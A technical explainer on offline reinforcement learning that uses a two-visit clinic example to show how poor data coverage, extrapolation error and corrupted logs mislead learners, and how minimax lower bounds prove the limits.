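# How Low-Quality and Adversarial Behaviour Data Mislead Offline Reinforcement Learning, and What Lower Bounds Prove About It

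## Offline learning, behaviour policies and coverage

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, the learner, observes a situation, chooses an action, collects a reward and arrives in a new situation. It tries to find a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. In online reinforcement learning, the usual form, the learner finds this rule by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must find the rule from a fixed dataset of past interactions, often a log kept for other reasons, without taking any actions itself. Old logs are attractive in fields where new data are expensive, slow or dangerous to collect, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as examples.

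An online learner that overrates an action will eventually try it and discover the error. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the behaviour policy, which chose the actions in the log, limits what anyone can conclude from that log.

### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (situations), a set of actions, and a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode. A reward function r gives the immediate payoff of action a in state s, by convention between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

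In a simple example, a clinic sees each patient twice, so H = 2. A patient is either ill or recovering, and everyone is ill at the first visit. At each visit the doctor prescribes a painkiller or an antibiotic. The reward rates the patient's week after the visit. For an ill patient, it is 0.4 with the painkiller and 0.2 with the antibiotic. For a recovering patient, it is 1 with the painkiller and 0.9 with the antibiotic, which has side effects. Of the patients who take the painkiller after the first visit, 10% are recovering by the second, compared with 80% of those who take the antibiotic.

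A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state at every step. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The value function V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s onwards, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the rewards and transition probabilities are known, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, using

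Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + the average of Vₕ₊₁ over the possible next states,

where V in each state is the largest of the Q-values there. At the second visit nothing follows, so the painkiller wins in both states and is worth 0.4 to an ill patient and 1 to a recovering one. At the first visit the painkiller has a Q-value of 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, and the antibiotic has 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.08. The best policy therefore starts with the antibiotic and switches to the painkiller. A learner that looked only at immediate rewards would get the first visit wrong.

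Many papers instead let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), then takes the place of H.

### The log and the behaviour policy

The offline learner is not given any of these numbers. It has a dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states. The behaviour policy is the policy that chose those actions. One log may contain actions from several behaviour policies, all of which may be unknown. Theorists often simplify further by treating the records as independent draws from a single distribution over state-action pairs. Chen and colleagues also assume that the reward function is known in advance, which they regard as a minor convenience; in the clinic, the learner has to estimate the rewards from the log as well.

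The usual measure of success is the suboptimality gap, the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learned one. If the learned policy prescribes the painkiller at both visits, the gap is 1.08 − 0.86 = 0.22. The typical goal is a gap of at most ε, the target accuracy, with high probability.

How hard this is depends on how often the log contains the relevant state-action pairs. A policy's occupancy is the probability with which it visits each state-action pair in a given environment. Under the best policy, every patient is ill at the first visit and takes the antibiotic. At the second visit, 80% of patients are recovering and 20% are ill, and all of them take the painkiller. The behaviour policy's occupancy determines how often each pair appears in the data.

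### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the pairs that a given policy visits. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, built their analysis on a single number for it, the coverage coefficient C*:

C* = the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of (occupancy under the best policy) / (frequency in the data).

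With a fixed horizon, one takes the ratio separately at each step. Pairs that the best policy never visits contribute zero, however rare they are in the log. C* is at least 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to the same total. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data and is infinite when the log lacks a pair that the best policy visits.

For a single decision in a single state, C* is one divided by the best action's share of the data. If 1% of the records show the best action, C* = 1/0.01 = 100. In a dataset of 10,000 records, about 100 give direct evidence about that action.

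Now suppose the clinic's doctors give the antibiotic to 1% of first-visit patients and the painkiller to everyone else, and give everyone the painkiller at the second visit. The ratio at the first visit is again 100. At the second visit the doctors do exactly what the best policy does, but the data are still thin because only 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.7% of their patients come back recovering, against 80% under the best policy. The ratio there is about 7.5, and C* stays at 100 because it is the maximum. Coverage can therefore fail because of earlier choices as well as present ones. It can also fail because the patients differ. C* compares the patients in the log with those the new policy will treat, and a log from a children's ward covers elderly patients badly whatever the doctors prescribed.

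A learner can't compute C* from the log alone, because the numerator is the occupancy of the policy it is trying to find. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated confidence, recommends estimating proxies for coverage before trying to improve on existing practice, and delaying deployment when they look poor. Steier also states that an infinite coefficient makes consistent improvement impossible without further assumptions. This is right about reaching the policy that the data fail to cover, but the log can still be useful for learning other policies. Rashidinejad and colleagues define the same ratio for any policy, and show in the single-state case that a suitably cautious learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, optimal or not.

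Uniform coverage is a much stronger condition, requiring the data to cover every state-action pair, including those that no sensible policy would visit. If each pair makes up at least a share μ of the data, then C* is at most 1/μ. Uniform coverage therefore guarantees a finite C*, but a finite C* does not guarantee uniform coverage. Earlier analyses commonly assumed a condition like this. Chen and colleagues call it often unrealistic, because the learner does not control how the data is collected, and possibly unnecessary, because the aim is to find one good policy rather than evaluate all of them.

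Linear models describe each state-action pair by a vector of features φ(s, a) and predict its value as a weighted sum of them. For these models, the coverage condition requires the data to vary in every feature direction, meaning that the average of φφᵀ over the data is at least cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is a positive constant. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage* (2023) lists this among the standard coverage assumptions. If a clinic always raises the dose in step with the patient's age, for example, no analyst can use its log to separate the effect of the dose from that of age, however many patients the log contains.

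### Two meanings of low quality

People who call a dataset "low quality" may mean that the behaviour policy earned little reward or, as a separate problem, that it left out what the best policy does. Here are five logs that the clinic might have produced, each with the average return of the doctors' rule and the resulting C*.

| Doctors' rule | Average return | C* |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy (antibiotic, then painkiller) | 1.080 | 1 |
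| Antibiotic at every visit | 0.960 | infinite |
| Coin toss at every visit | 0.893 | 3.6 |
| Painkiller, except for 1% of first visits | 0.862 | 100 |
| Painkiller at every visit | 0.860 | infinite |

Doctors who always prescribe the antibiotic treat their patients better than the coin-tossers do, but their log contains no painkiller prescriptions. A learner can copy them and get a return of 0.96, but it can't learn from their log that switching to the painkiller at the second visit would help. The coin-tossers' log, given enough patients, contains everything a learner needs to reach 1.08. The policies in the last two rows have almost the same return, but only one of their logs contains any evidence about the antibiotic.

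*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes measuring the two properties separately, using the average return of the recorded episodes and the number of distinct state-action pairs in the data, both normalised to make datasets comparable. In 6,750 training runs across six environments, methods that put no constraint on the learned policy needed many distinct pairs to find a good policy. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, was competitive with the best offline methods when the recorded returns were high. The pair count is a cruder measure than C* because it counts every pair equally, regardless of how often the pair occurs or whether the best policy ever visits it.

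*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that a random policy covers the available actions well, but only in the states it reaches, so random behaviour is not the ideal source of data. This limitation matters little over two visits. But if a course has ten visits and a single wrong choice between two drugs ends the treatment, a doctor who tosses a coin at each visit completes the course with one patient in 1,024, so C* is 1,024.

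How much random behaviour data harms offline learning depends on the problem. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) studied job-shop scheduling, where the task is to assign operations to machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Policies trained on schedules from a random rule outperformed policies trained on schedules from stronger methods such as genetic algorithms. The researchers' explanation is that every rule, even a random one, places every operation, so no episode fails partway and all have the same length. Each step also carries a penalty exactly equal to the delay it adds. They note that in robotics and video games, by contrast, random policies tend to produce short, failed episodes, and uniformly random data are usually the weakest training source.

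*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found in its experiments that performance generally improved with broader coverage of states, even when the recorded actions got worse. It recommends collecting data for coverage, particularly around the states that the best policy is likely to visit, which are the states that enter C*.

### Three faults in the data

The problem so far has been that the log contains too little or no data about what the best policy does. Chance alone can also make a poor action look good when the log has few records of it. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each action by a lower confidence bound so that rarely tried actions are valued less.

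A complete log can still mislead the learner if it comes from a different environment. Suppose the learner has to advise our clinic but receives records from clinics elsewhere. Each of those clinics is a data source, meaning one environment with its own behaviour policy that contributes a labelled part of the dataset. In one region the bacteria are resistant, and only 10% of patients who start on the antibiotic come back recovering. The antibiotic's value at the first visit there is 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.66, well below the painkiller's 0.86. Even if doctors in that region chose between the drugs by coin toss for a million patients and kept perfect records, a learner using their log would still rank the drugs in the wrong order for our clinic.

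Finally, an adversary may corrupt a fraction η of the records. In the log with C* = 100, an adversary who can change 1% of the records can rewrite the outcome of every first visit that involved the antibiotic.

C* measures only the missing-data fault. It compares how often pairs occur, on the assumption that the recorded outcomes came from the environment in question. A log that comes from perturbed sources or contains falsified outcomes can therefore have an excellent C* and still make the wrong drug look better.

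A minimax lower bound limits how much a better algorithm could recover from each of these faults. It states that every learner has at least a certain error on some problem in a class. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound for missing data, showing that the number of records any learner needs grows in proportion to C*. On the hardest problems, a log with C* = 100 therefore has to be about ten times as long as one with C* = 10 to allow the same accuracy.

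## Why rarely tried actions mislead a learner

A log that consists almost entirely of good decisions can still lead a learner to a bad one. The simplest example is a bandit, a decision problem with a single state and a single step. Its actions are called "arms", after the lever of a slot machine. The offline learner has a log of which arms the behaviour policy pulled and the reward from each pull, and must choose one arm.

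### The luckiest arm

Choosing the arm with the highest average payment in the log can fail when some arms have rarely been tried. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with a bandit in which the best arm always pays 1/2, while every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Suppose a log of 1,000 records contains 910 pulls of the best arm and one pull of each of 90 other arms. On average, 22 or 23 of those 90 pulls will have paid 1. Each arm that paid has an observed average of 1, double that of the best arm, so the learner chooses one of them and has a suboptimality gap of 1/4. It avoids this error only if none of the 90 pulls paid, which has a probability of 0.75⁹⁰, less than one in a hundred billion.

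The coverage coefficient C* does not reflect this problem. It is about 1.1, close to its minimum of 1, because the best arm makes up 91% of the log. A single rare arm would do little harm, since the learner would wrongly choose it a quarter of the time, for an expected gap of 1/16. But the learner takes the maximum over 90 rare arms, and at least one of them will almost certainly look best by luck. Extra data help slowly. Even with ten pulls of each rare arm, the chance that at least one averaged more than 1/2 would be 83%.

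Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a general version. For any gap below 0.3 and any log of at least 500 records, there is a bandit with C* of at most 1.1 on which the highest-average rule has at least that expected gap. The conference version of their paper states this for two arms, but the proof in the full version uses N³ arms for a log of N records, so nearly every rare arm in the log appears exactly once. With a fixed set of arms, a long enough log would contain many pulls of each, and the problem would fade. It does not fade for a robot that can set its motors to any force in a continuous range, because no log can contain many trials of every force.

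### Scoring arms by a lower confidence bound

To apply pessimism here, the lower-confidence-bound rule gives each arm the score

observed average − √(log(2A/δ) / (2n)),

and chooses the arm with the highest score. Here A is the number of arms, n is how often the log shows this arm, and δ is the probability of error that the learner will accept. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent payments between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies within one penalty of its observed average.

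In the example, A = 91, and we can take δ = 1/1000. The best arm has a penalty of 0.08 and a score of about 0.42. An arm that gave a reward of 1 on its only pull has a penalty of 2.46 and a score of about −1.46. To score higher than the best arm, a rare arm would need to have given a reward of 1 on each of 18 pulls, which has a chance of one in 69 billion.

The rule works whenever all the confidence intervals hold. In that case, the best arm's true mean is at most its score plus twice its penalty. The chosen arm's score is at least as high as the best arm's, and its true mean is at least as high as its own score. The gap between the two arms' true means is therefore at most twice the best arm's penalty. This bound is 0.16 in the example, which rules out every arm worth 1/4. The bound does not depend on the rare arms' penalties, and the number of arms affects it only through the logarithm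 of A. Since the logged data contain roughly N/C* pulls of the best arm, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee weakens as the data cover the best arm less well. If one of the 90 rare arms always yielded 0.9, its score after one pull would be −1.56, and the rule would choose the arm that yields 1/2 instead. C* would then be 1,000, equal to the number of records, and the bound would allow a gap of any size.

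This is also why pessimism is harder to justify without assumptions about coverage. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studied a family of rules that adjust each arm's average up or down by a confidence term. By the ordinary worst-case standard, optimistic and pessimistic rules in this family are all nearly optimal for bandits with finitely many arms. The worst case includes problems where the least-tried arm is best, and no rule can handle those well. Pessimism does better than optimism under a standard that weights problems differently, as it does when Rashidinejad and colleagues limit C*.

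### How the error spreads to earlier steps

In a problem with several steps, the learner takes the highest estimated value at each step and uses it to estimate values for the step before. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this inflates values even if every estimate is right on average, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose every state offers ten actions, each with a true reward of 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The largest estimate is then 0.6 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Over ten steps, a learner working backwards would value the start at about 6, when its true value is 5.

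The inflation is largest for the actions with the least data, so it can change how the learner ranks actions, whereas equal inflation for every action would not. This learner would reject a route worth 5.5 even though the data cover that route thoroughly.

Some actions are missing from the log altogether. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the Q-function, goes through the records and moves each Q(s, a) towards the target

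r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where s′ is the recorded next state. Each record supplies s, a, r and s′, but the maximum covers every action available in s′, including those that nobody took there. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

In the clinic where the doctors prescribe the painkiller at every visit, a learner might keep a table of Q-values that all start at 2, the highest conceivable return over two visits. The records contain no antibiotic prescriptions, so the antibiotic's entries stay at 2. At the second visit, the painkiller's entries settle at 0.4 for ill patients and 1 for recovering ones, so the antibiotic has the higher value for both. The painkiller's entry at the first visit then becomes 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, which is higher than the antibiotic's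 2. The learner will prescribe the painkiller first and the antibiotic second, with an estimated return of 2.4. Its true expected return is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.67, less than the doctors' 0.86.

The highest entry in this table is for giving the painkiller at the first visit, which the doctors did in every episode of the log. The error in that entry came from an action the doctors never took. If all the entries had started at 0, the learner would have copied the doctors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this dependence on starting values is general. Q-learning from a fixed log finds the best policy for a fictitious environment in which every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting entry.

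When a neural network replaces the table, it extrapolates the value of an unrecorded action from the pairs it has seen. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) notes that training never directly reduces the error in that value, because no record contains the action. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the same two steps: maximisation selects the overestimates, and bootstrapping, which computes one estimate from another, passes them back.

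Fujimoto and colleagues name two further causes, which affect even actions that appear in the log. A few records of an action give a distorted picture of where it leads. Training also minimises the average error over the log, so the network may fit rare state-action pairs badly.

In experiments on a simulated one-legged robot, DDPG, a standard method, learned offline from three kinds of log. The first contained a million steps with a lot of random variation in the actions, to give broad coverage. The second came from an expert. The third came from an online learner during its own training, and the offline learner trained on the same records at the same time. In all three cases, the offline learner did markedly worse than the behaviour policy, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. On the expert's log, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it had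 overestimated.

The side-by-side test gives the clearest evidence because both learners used the same method and data. When the online learner overestimated an action, it tried that action, and the result corrected its estimate. The offline learner overestimated other actions, which neither learner was trying, so no results corrected those estimates.

### Caution at every step

Limiting which actions the learner considers can help with extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues train a second network to propose actions like those in the log, and the learner chooses the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the tabular version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. In the clinic above, the tabular version would prescribe the painkiller twice and get 0.86.

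Rashidinejad and colleagues instead extend the lower confidence bound to many steps. Their method works backwards as usual but subtracts a penalty from every Q-value before taking the maximum:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward − penalty + γ × the estimated average of V over the next states.

The penalty is again inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records of the pair. As in the bandit, the gap depends on the penalties of the best policy's own actions. It is at most twice the discounted sum of those penalties along the best policy's path, plus a term that vanishes with more rounds of calculation. Other actions that look good by luck do no harm, because their penalties cancel the overestimates before they can spread.

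With S states, this leads to a gap of order √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)). Doubling the effective horizon therefore multiplies the number of records needed by 32. The researchers believe a more refined penalty would reduce this factor to 8, the smallest allowed by their proof of the best possible rate.

### Long chains of estimates

Even with good coverage, small errors can build up over a long horizon. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a deterministic chain of states, the total error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. A one-step error is the difference between the estimate for a state-action pair and the target computed from the next pair. Training reduces these one-step errors, so the training error can be small even when the value estimates for the starting states are badly wrong. If the one-step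 errors have a typical size of 0.1 and random signs, they add up to about 5 over 2,500 steps. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 250. Taking a maximum over actions tends to select errors that share a sign, so rarely tried actions push the total towards the larger figure.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the horizon with a "combination lock", a line of up to 4,096 states where one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. The data covered every state-action pair equally, so rare actions could not explain any errors. A method that looks one step ahead still made much larger value errors than one that looks 64 steps ahead, even though their training errors were similar. The one-step method's errors grew with the distance from the end, and larger networks made little difference.

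A 64-step method adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. This leaves far fewer estimates to chain together, but each target includes the consequences of whatever the behaviour policy did in those 64 steps. Xu and colleagues inserted wrong actions into the combination-lock data at random but kept the recorded outcomes accurate. At the lowest rate, 0.2%, about 88% of the 64-step segments contained no inserted mistake, yet the 64-step method's value estimates still diverged. The mistakes did not affect the one-step method, but on clean data its error was about a thousand times larger on a lock with 4,096 states than on one with 512.

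Their own method continues past a recorded action only if its current estimates rate that action at least as highly as several alternatives drawn from a model of the behaviour policy. It had the smallest errors at every lock length. In their tests on simulated robots, 77% of its targets still extended only one step ahead, so the gain came from choosing carefully which recorded actions to follow. They acknowledge that this choice relies on the learner's own ranking of actions, which sparse data can distort.

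### Copying the behaviour policy

A learner could avoid estimating values by copying the behaviour policy, which in a bandit means choosing the most-pulled arm regardless of its rewards. If C* is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the behaviour policy's pulls, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the error of this rule then falls exponentially with the length of the log. For a best arm with a 60% share and a log of 1,000 records, the probability of choosing the wrong arm is below one in 700 million. If C* is above 2, copying can fail completely. When the best arm has a 40% share and a worse arm has the other 60%, a longer log makes the learner more likely to choose the worse arm.

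The lower-confidence-bound rule uses a penalty of √(L/n), where a larger L means more caution. L is about 6 in the example with 91 arms. At L = 0 the rule chooses the arm with the highest average, and as L grows it comes to choose the most-pulled arm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting is optimal both above and below C* = 2. To match the exponentially small error of copying, L has to keep growing as the log grows. But in a log of 600 records, where 100 show the best arm and 500 show a slightly worse one, a learner with L = 6 chooses the best arm only if its observed average is ahead by about 0.14. With L = 100, the lead has to be about 0.55. The learner would need to know C* to choose between these settings, and it cannot determine C* from the log.

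The case for copying mostly disappears once there are several states. Suppose a clinic will treat two types of patient, 80% common and 20% unusual, and each type needs a different drug. In its log, 64% of the records show common patients on the right drug, 16% show unusual patients on the right drug, and 20% show unusual patients on the wrong one. C* is only 1.25. A learner that copies the most common choice for each type will still give every unusual patient the wrong drug, however long the log is, even though the recorded outcomes show which drug is right. If the right drug has reward 1 and the wrong one 0, the learner's average reward stays 0.2 below the best possible.

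Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the same can happen for any C* between 1 and 2, with a gap that approaches C* − 1. They also prove that, with at least two states and a single decision, the lower-confidence-bound rule is as good as any method for every value of C*, up to logarithmic factors. Its gap is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N. No method can achieve the exponentially small error in this setting, because there may always be some unusual type of patient for whom the log doesn't include the right drug.

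Many practical methods reward the learner both for high estimated value and for staying close to the recorded actions. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the recorded actions are suboptimal, any fixed weight on imitation keeps the learner from reaching the best policy. In its example, an action is a point in the plane, the best action is (0, 0), and the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). A learner that gives equal weight to the squared distances from these two points settles at (1, 1), even if its value estimates are perfect.

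### When offline learning beats imitation

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared copying with pessimistic offline learning on multi-step tasks where an episode's total reward is at most 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they bound the gap from copying by (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N. The first term reflects the behaviour policy's shortcomings and does not shrink as the dataset grows, whereas their bound for the pessimistic method, √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N, shrinks to zero.

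With data from a perfect expert, C* is 1 and copying has the better bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that bound in the worst case. The remaining error comes from states missing from the log, and rewards recorded in other states don't help with those unless the learner can generalise.

Even when the data come from an expert who acts perfectly, C* exceeds 1 if the learner will start from different states than the expert did. In small grid mazes, copying the expert did best when the starting states matched, but offline learning did much better than copying when they differed.

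The comparison also depends on how many states are critical. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways, and most mistakes are reversible. The moment of grasping is critical, because few actions succeed. In non-critical states, a learner that uses rewards can quickly identify the acceptable actions, while one that copies the expert keeps repeating the expert's occasional bad ones. In critical states, such as those on a walk along a cliff edge where any wrong step is fatal, the two do equally well. Kumar and colleagues prove that offline learning is at least as good as copying, up to constant factors, if critical states take up at most 1/H of the time, or about one step per episode of H steps. The proof assumes that states appear in the log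 as often as the best policy visits them, and that the log has enough records of every action in every state.

Rewards also allow a learner to combine parts of different episodes. Suppose half of the clinic's doctors always prescribe the antibiotic and half always prescribe the painkiller. The best policy is the antibiotic followed by the painkiller, which no episode in the log follows. A learner that estimates values can still find it, because the log includes the results of each drug at each visit. A common compromise, filtered cloning, copies only the episodes with the highest returns. Here the top 5% are painkiller patients who happened to recover, with a return of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the filter picks out lucky episodes much as the highest-average rule picks out lucky arms. Copying these episodes means prescribing the painkiller at every visit, which has an average return of 0.86, compared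 with 0.96 for always prescribing the antibiotic.

Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that offline learning from a noisy expert can beat copying a perfect one, given the same amount of data. A noisy expert's data shows what happens after a mistake, which a learner can use to avoid or recover from mistakes. Their theoretical support for this is weak. They compare a gap that grows with √H to one that grows with H, but the constants chosen for the √H bound make it larger than 1, and no gap can exceed 1 in the tasks they consider.

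The experiments are more convincing. In a simulated task where a robot had to pick up an object, place it and open a drawer, copying the expert succeeded 14.5% of the time. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that deliberately underestimates values, succeeded 85.7% of the time when trained on the same amount of noisy data. When trained on expert data alone, it succeeded 23.5% of the time after tuning. Without tuning, it was generally no better than copying, and on some tasks, such as opening a door from human demonstrations, copying did better even after tuning.

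## How a lower bound proves that the data are insufficient

Cautious learners and learners that copy both do badly when the log contains little evidence about the best action, but that doesn't show whether another method could do better with the same log. A minimax lower bound limits how well any method can do in the worst case, including methods not yet invented and those that would need unlimited computing power. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove such a bound with Le Cam's two-point method, a standard statistical argument that needs only two environments.

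### Two environments with almost the same log

The theorist looks for two environments that have different best actions but produce datasets with nearly the same distribution. The learner sees only the dataset, so it must behave in nearly the same way in both environments and cannot reliably choose the best action in both.

Suppose a bandit has two arms, one common and one rare, that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The common arm gives 1 with probability 1/2. The rare arm gives 1 with probability 1/2 − Δ in environment A and 1/2 + Δ in environment B, so the common arm is better in A and the rare arm is better in B. Choosing the wrong arm lowers the expected reward by Δ in either environment. The behaviour policy pulls the rare arm with probability 1/C* in both. Suppose also that the learner knows all of this except whether it is in A or B.

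If the behaviour policy never pulled the rare arm, the log would have the same distribution in A and B. A learner that chose the rare arm with probability q would err with probability q in A and 1 − q in B, and one of these is at least 1/2. A longer log from the same policy would not help, so when C* is infinite, no learner can be sure of finding the best policy without further assumptions.

With some pulls of the rare arm, the datasets from A and B differ slightly. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of a dataset x in A and B, then

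KL = the sum, over all possible datasets x, of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely the dataset is in A than in B. When A is the true environment, the divergence is the average strength of the evidence for A, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The divergences of independent records add, so N records have N times the divergence of one.

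Whatever the learner does, the larger of its two error probabilities is at least (1/4)exp(−KL). This lower bound is 25% for a divergence of 0 and 9% for a divergence of 1. For a divergence of 10 it is about one in 88,000, so it rules out very little.

### Where √(C*/N) comes from

A record of the common arm is equally likely in A and B, so it adds nothing to the divergence. A record of the rare arm, which turns up with probability 1/C*, adds

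2Δ log((1 + 2Δ)/(1 − 2Δ)), or about 8Δ² when Δ is small.

The whole log therefore has a divergence of about 8Δ²N/C*.

The theorist can choose Δ. Increasing it makes each error cause a larger loss, but also makes errors easier to avoid. Setting the divergence to 1 is a reasonable compromise and gives Δ = √(C*/(8N)). Every learner then has an error probability of at least 9% in one of the environments, so its expected suboptimality gap there is at least 0.09Δ, which is proportional to √(C*/N). In their proof, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a looser estimate of the divergence, 200Δ²N/C*, which changes the constant but not the rate.

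With N = 10,000 and C* = 100, Δ is about 0.035. The log contains about 100 pulls of the rare arm, and the average of 100 rewards typically differs from its true mean by 0.05, more than the difference the learner must detect. A learner that picks the rare arm whenever its observed average exceeds 1/2 errs about 24% of the time, so the 9% in the bound is conservative. If the behaviour policy had pulled both arms equally often, C* would be 2 and Δ only 0.005. At C* = 100, the bound shows that even 125,000 records are too few to detect a difference of Δ = 0.01 reliably.

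The guarantee for the lower-confidence-bound rule shrinks at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on its rate when C* is at least 2. Only the rates match, however. With a permitted error probability of 1/1000, the rule guarantees a gap of at most 0.41 in this example, whereas the lower bound on the expected gap is about 0.003. The rule would choose the rare arm only if that arm's average reached about 0.68, so it would almost always be right in A and wrong in B, where it would lose 0.035. Pessimism fixes in advance which of the two errors to risk, but it does not remove the risk.

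### Why the construction needs C* of at least 2

The log in this example has a C* of 100 in B but only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, in A, because A's best arm is the common one. A learner that cannot distinguish A from B therefore also cannot tell whether its coverage is excellent or poor.

For the bound to apply to problems with a coverage coefficient of at most C*, both environments must meet that limit. In A, the best arm's share of the log is 1 − 1/C*, which must be at least 1/C*, so C* must be at least 2. Below 2, each of the two arms would need more than half of the same behaviour policy's pulls.

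To get a bound for C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues let the behaviour policy differ between the two environments, so that it chooses the best arm with probability 1/C* in each. The environments then differ in how often each arm is chosen as well as in the rewards, so little data is needed to tell them apart. The lower bound therefore shrinks exponentially with the length of the log, N. For C* = 1.5 it is proportional to 2⁻ᴺ, so it does not rule out the very small errors that copying achieves.

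### Many states and Fano's inequality

Comparing two environments is not enough when there are many states. Suppose a clinic treats 100 types of patient, each with a common and a rare treatment, and each rare treatment may be slightly better or slightly worse than the common one. A log of 10,000 patients with C* = 100 then contains, on average, one record of the rare treatment for each type. The learner must decide which treatment is better for each type, and the theorist wants to show that it will get many of these decisions wrong at once.

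Fano's inequality handles this by comparing many environments together. If nature picks one of M environments at random, any learner that tries to identify it from the data has an error probability of at least

1 − (D + log 2)/log M,

where D is the largest divergence between the datasets of any two of them. Rashidinejad and colleagues select at least exp(S/8) environments for a problem with S states, such that any two disagree about the best action in at least a quarter of the states. No policy can then do well in two of them, so a learner with a small gap would have to identify the right one.

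With 800 states, for example, there are at least e¹⁰⁰ environments, and the error probability is at least 50% even if the divergence between any two is 49. The two-environment bound would be about 10⁻²² at this divergence, because the data are sufficient to tell any given pair apart. But with so many candidates, some wrong environment is likely to fit the data better than the true one by luck, much as one of many rare arms is likely to have a lucky average.

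Since log M grows in proportion to S, the divergence can grow with S too, and the theorist can hide a difference of order √(SC*/N) in every state. For contextual bandits, which have several states but only one decision, the full result covers every C* of at least 1. Provided that S is at least 2, every learner has an expected gap, on some problem, of at least a constant times

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

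or a constant if that is smaller. The lower-confidence-bound rule has the same rate.

The C* − 1 in the first term comes from the construction for C* between 1 and 2. A share C* − 1 of the patients are of difficult types, for whom two treatments appear equally often in the log. The rest are of a type with only one possible treatment. When C* − 1 is small, each difficult type has few records, so a larger difference between the two treatments, of order √(S/((C* − 1)N)), can go undetected. But the resulting errors affect only a share C* − 1 of patients, so the average loss is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N). When C* is 1, the log contains only correct decisions and this term is zero. The remaining S/N comes from states that are missing from the log.

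### Many steps

For problems that continue indefinitely with a discount factor γ of at least 1/2, the bound becomes a constant times

√(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N),

up to the largest possible gap, which is of order 1/(1 − γ). The powers of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), come from the design of the hard instance. For C* of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues use many copies of a small environment with one real decision. One action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the other leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. The good state pays 1 at every step, the bad one pays nothing, and the learner stays in either for a long time.

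A wrong decision therefore reduces the value by about Δ/(1 − γ). Because the stays are long, only about a fraction 1 − γ of the logged steps involve a decision, so the theorist can choose a Δ of order √(SC*/((1 − γ)N)) that can't be detected from the log. Substituting this Δ gives a loss of order √(SC*/((1 − γ)³N)), so when the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) doubles, keeping the loss the same requires eight times as many records.

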